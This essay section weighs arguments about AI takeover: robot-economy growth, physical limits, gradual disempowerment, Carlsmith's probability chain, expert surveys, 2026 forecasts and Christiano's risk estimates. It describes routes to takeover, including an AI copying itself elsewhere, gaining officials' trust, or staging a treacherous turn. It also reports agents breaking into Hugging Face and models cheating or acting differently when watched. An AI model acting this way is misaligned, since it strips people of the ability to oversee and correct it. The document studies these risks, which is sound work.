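Suppose a robot economy starts by producing $1 billion worth of goods and services a year. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion, or 120,000 times as much. Since

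$1 billion × 2¹⁷ ≈ $131 trillion

the robot economy would need about 17 doublings to overtake the present world economy. At one doubling a year this takes 17 years, and at one a week it takes about four months. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would take just over eight years.

To do without people, an AI would probably need only enough industry to supply its own chips, power, repairs and defence. It is unclear how much industry that would take, because today's chip industry depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, and the AI and its robots would have to replace all of them or find simpler methods.

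Robot production is currently growing much more slowly than in these examples. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. At that rate, 17 doublings would take 51 years. A shortage of high-precision reducers, gear units that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise, but output can't grow much faster than current trends until new factories open.

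If the million robots a month in *AI 2027* were all humanoids, production would be 24 times Epoch AI's estimated limit. Reaching that rate would require governments and companies to convert existing factories on a huge scale. If a robot economy doubled every year, people would see it long before it became large, so an AI relying on this route would need people to want the robot economy to grow.

### Limits that thinking cannot remove

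Much of the delay in building things comes from physical processes that take time however intelligent the builder is. Concrete has to harden, crops and cells have to grow, and ships have to cross the ocean. A better plan can remove wasted time, but some steps still have to follow one another, as do experiments when each depends on the result of the last. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person would therefore spend most of its time waiting for these steps to finish.

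An AI could avoid some of these delays by running many experiments at once, choosing more informative ones or using simulations where the physics is well understood. It could also take over existing equipment rather than build its own. These shortcuts make a takeover within years more plausible than one within a week. They are least certain to help with inventions far beyond present science, because nobody can know in advance how many experiments those would take.

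Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that people who fear superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they describe as the ability to change one's environment. Humans owe much of their power to tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, and will use AI as another tool. A very capable model with no access to a bank account, a laboratory or a weapon has little power, and companies and governments decide what access to give it.

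Narayanan and Kapoor expect those decisions to come slowly. Inventing a technology can take much less time than developing useful products from it, and organisations then need years to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise production. In risky areas such as medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to perform well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

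Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits most of the economy better than it fits AI companies, where adoption can be very fast, as Anthropic's growing use of Claude in research shows. Slow adoption also doesn't restrain a system that takes access without permission, as the agents that entered Hugging Face did, and a record of good behaviour in minor tasks is poor protection against a treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that companies don't have to rely on an AI's good intentions, because they can limit each system's access, monitor what it does and keep ways to shut it down, as they already do with untrusted people and software. How well this works will depend on whether companies pay for those precautions when competitors don't.

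An AI that openly tried to take over would also face resistance. Governments control armies and can disconnect power lines, and the owners of other AIs could use those AIs to search for stolen computing power or trace money. A decisive lead over other projects would weaken this resistance, as would an agreement among the AIs. But even a large lead in software might not help much against a government willing to bomb a data centre, unless the AI had copied itself elsewhere or gained influence over the people giving the orders.

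### Handing over control voluntarily

An AI that people have put in charge doesn't have to overcome human resistance. Companies give their AI agents passwords because agents without them are less useful. An official who always gets good advice from an AI may stop checking that advice, as happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. A system with unintended goals could gain more power this way than by hacking, and with less risk.

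*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no AI planned to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people care enough to repeat them. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, human preferences could lose their influence even if every law stays in force.

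The process could begin with sensible decisions, such as a company replacing staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from the companies that own the AI, and it has less reason to listen to people whose work and taxes it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and AI-written media, which makes it harder for voters to change course. A country that slows down to protect its people may fall behind one that doesn't.

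This argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, a decisive lead or a treacherous turn. It can hold even if AIs do exactly what their owners ask, since the harm comes from how institutions use them. It is also compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption, because power can shift slowly too.

Critics can reply that people would see this coming and could still vote to tax AI companies, give every citizen a share in them, or require humans to make certain decisions. Owners would also have good reasons to keep control, so most of the power might end up with a few people rather than with nobody. Kulveit and colleagues think such measures would be difficult to maintain once the institutions that enforce them also rely on AI. A parliament could order its ministries to stop using AI, but the order would be hard to carry out if nobody there still knew how to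 do the work.

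## How probable the whole chain is

The takeover that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe requires all seven assumptions to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance of all seven is about 21%. At 90% each it is 48%, and at 50% each it is less than 1%. Critics often object that a story with many steps can be improbable even when every step sounds plausible. Yudkowsky thinks multiplying probabilities in this way tends to make real dangers look smaller than they are.

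### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of such a chain is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

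| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
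| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

His premises mention neither an intelligence explosion nor a project with a decisive lead, and the fifth also covers cases where many systems take power between them. The takeover Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe is one way his premises could come true, so anyone who accepts his numbers should give it a lower probability than his total.

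Several reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same premises. Soares's combined estimate was at least 77%, Kokotajlo's was about 65%, and Thorstad's was less than one in a million. Listing the premises helped them see where they disagreed but did little to reduce the disagreement.

### When multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such lists the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of clearing each one, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One upset can't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, but Yudkowsky argues that almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages and hesitates to call any stage nearly certain.

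Part of the trouble is that the steps may depend on one another. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each with a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Now suppose they all depend on how hard it is to control what an AI wants, and that "hard" and "easy" are equally likely. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all three is

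½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

This is almost three times the first answer. A forecaster can reach it by multiplying only if she raises the probability of the second step to 82% when she supposes the first has happened, and that of the third to 89% when she supposes both have. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way. Yudkowsky doubts that people who write down conditional probabilities imagine the world in which the earlier steps came true.

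Dependence between the premises can also lower the product of their probabilities. An AI failure that cost a trillion dollars would probably make governments much more willing to shut systems down, which is a reason to give Carlsmith's fifth premise a probability well below 100%.

Yudkowsky also objects that a single chain leaves out other routes to the same end. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, could happen without any AI seeking power. If that route had a 4% chance and never overlapped with Carlsmith's, his original 5% would become 9%. Soares went further in 2022 and argued that the good outcome is the one with many requirements, since developers, governments and the AIs all have to get things right. If seven such requirements each had an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have a 21% chance of survival.

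Whoever lists the steps therefore strongly influences the answer. But a detailed story cannot be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, so the one-week takeover scenario from 2008 must be less likely than AI takeover in general.

### Gaps in the basic case

In her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace reduced the case for existential risk from AI to three claims: superhuman AI systems will have goals, those goals will be bad for people, and the systems will be able to impose them. She looked for gaps in each.

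She first questions the word "goal". An AI could be purposeful enough to run a business without being the kind of consistent maximiser that would want the whole universe, and commercial pressure may favour only the milder kind. An AI might also learn human values well enough, much as image models learned to draw convincing human faces although nobody could write down exactly what makes a face look right. And an AI trying to overpower people would face people with good tools, including AI systems that have no goals of their own.

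Grace also objects that the argument would apply equally to corporations. A corporation can do more than any individual and pursues goals that don't fully match humanity's, yet corporations have not taken everything from everyone else. One can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and need somewhere to live. The comparison still shows that superhuman ability and imperfect goals are not enough for a takeover, so the argument also needs a claim about how large the AI's advantage would be.

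### What experts say when asked

In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Just over half saw at least about an even chance that, once AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same disaster resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second disaster is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording of the question probably influenced these answers a good deal.

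In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting other questions, spent months debating each other. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, which some people might survive.

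#### Interviews about automated research

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to find out why researchers disagree, and published the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often about compute.

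The main split was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers explained the split by saying that they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, and some added that strong believers often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.

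Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was recognising the good ones.

These interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of their participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten more through contacts and recommendations. Twenty out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to opinion in the field. The interviewers also did not ask how probable a takeover is.

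#### A warning from 22 authors

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and think it could automate all such research. They list loss of human control, possibly ending in extinction, among the dangers, but give no probability for an intelligence explosion or a takeover. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain.

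Chan and colleagues calculate how soon full automation could make progress ten times as fast, leaving aside limits on compute and data. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ (the gain from adding researchers) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast after between eight and nine doublings, or roughly 17 months.

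A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the rate of progress. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio would stay the same and progress would still accelerate, but a tenfold speedup would take about 32 months. Under this law, the ratio therefore determines whether an explosion happens, but not how much warning people would get.

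### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to change their dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published its forecasts often enough to show how much they change.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
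| December 2025 | AI that fully automates coding | 3–5 years later than the group's previous model |
| Early 2026 | AI that fully automates coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027 |

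The AI Futures Project published the December forecast in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the next one in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). When the dates moved later, Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his own estimate was around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the milestone in the last two rows as the point when a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They think this "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Individual forecasters in the group give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

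Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They interpret METR's estimate as a speedup of that size. Among the other methods they tried, a simple extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI leads give late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their earlier model that matched METR's estimate, the median moved to February 2027.

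This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods use evidence from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on reports by Anthropic's staff. If those are too high, the forecasts will be wrong together, like the correlated steps in the earlier example. Zvi also moved towards earlier dates, but he thinks the 2027 milestone has less than a 50% chance and worries that some people are overreacting.

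#### Christiano's odds

Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do. Paul Christiano has also estimated the risk of takeover. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and until recently headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In a lecture in November, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that even a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military.

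If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, Christiano would put the risk at roughly 50%. He hopes the odds will be much better because he expects companies to take more care, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. These estimates are his judgement, and he told his audience that no quantitative model supports them and that there is no set of similar past events to compare with.

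Paul Christiano gave shorter-term odds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If developers do not slow down, Christiano said, the chance of superintelligence within a year is perhaps one third. He thought the danger over the same year, which Zvi describes as loss of control, was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

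The one third applies only if nobody slows down, but Christiano's 10% apparently allows for a slowdown, since he said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Dividing 10% by one third therefore doesn't show that he gives superintelligence about a 30% chance of taking over.

Many people give Christiano's opinion extra weight because he spent years arguing for a gradual takeoff. In the interview he said his most obvious mistake had been to expect slower progress than happened. That record is a good reason to listen to him about speed, but a weaker reason to listen to him about whether the resulting systems would seize power.

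### What would count against the story

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one small test of their views, although some of Yudkowsky's critics complain that no observation could refute him. After their 2021 debate about takeoff speeds, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability, an impartial observer should shift the odds between their views by about a factor of two toward Yudkowsky's. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists had given the event about 9% and superforecasters about 2%.

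Yudkowsky's older picture, in which a small team builds the AI and little visibly changes before a threshold, has held up less well, since very large companies have improved their models in public for years. He can answer that the jump is still to come. That would make his theory consistent with the evidence so far, but it would also mean the theory can't be tested yet.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it has dates. By Kokotajlo's own account, reality was behind the scenario in December 2025, but Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI's effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. The next test will be whether AI can replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027. In *AI #194*, Zvi warns against treating an uneventful year as proof that the people who worried were wrong. He compares them with Nate Silver, who gave Trump a real chance of winning in 2016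 when others gave him almost none.

A miss should still count against the forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance in 2027 and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the second had given that result 90% and the first only 40%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of 2.25. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by a factor of six. A deliberate slowdown would spoil the test, because Lifland and colleagues forecast only what would happen without one.

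Field and colleagues also asked the researchers they interviewed which milestones they expected and what evidence would change their minds:

- One researcher at a nonprofit wanted someone to measure directly how much AI helps inside a leading company. METR has since tried, though much of its evidence remains secret.
- A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became good at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would work, so this has partly happened.
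- A PhD student wanted to see an AI propose a major new training method and show that it works on a large model, at a scale of around 30 billion parameters.

All of these tests concern how fast AI improves. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would confirm the first part of the takeover argument but would not settle the part about goals and power.

That later part is harder to test in advance, because a model planning a treacherous turn would behave well until then, so bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real harm.

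Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to the introduction to his lectures, the main difference was that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome or want to take over completely. If models became much more capable and investigators kept finding cheating without either attitude, Christiano's fears would become less plausible. But this evidence would be weaker if the models could tell when someone was watching.
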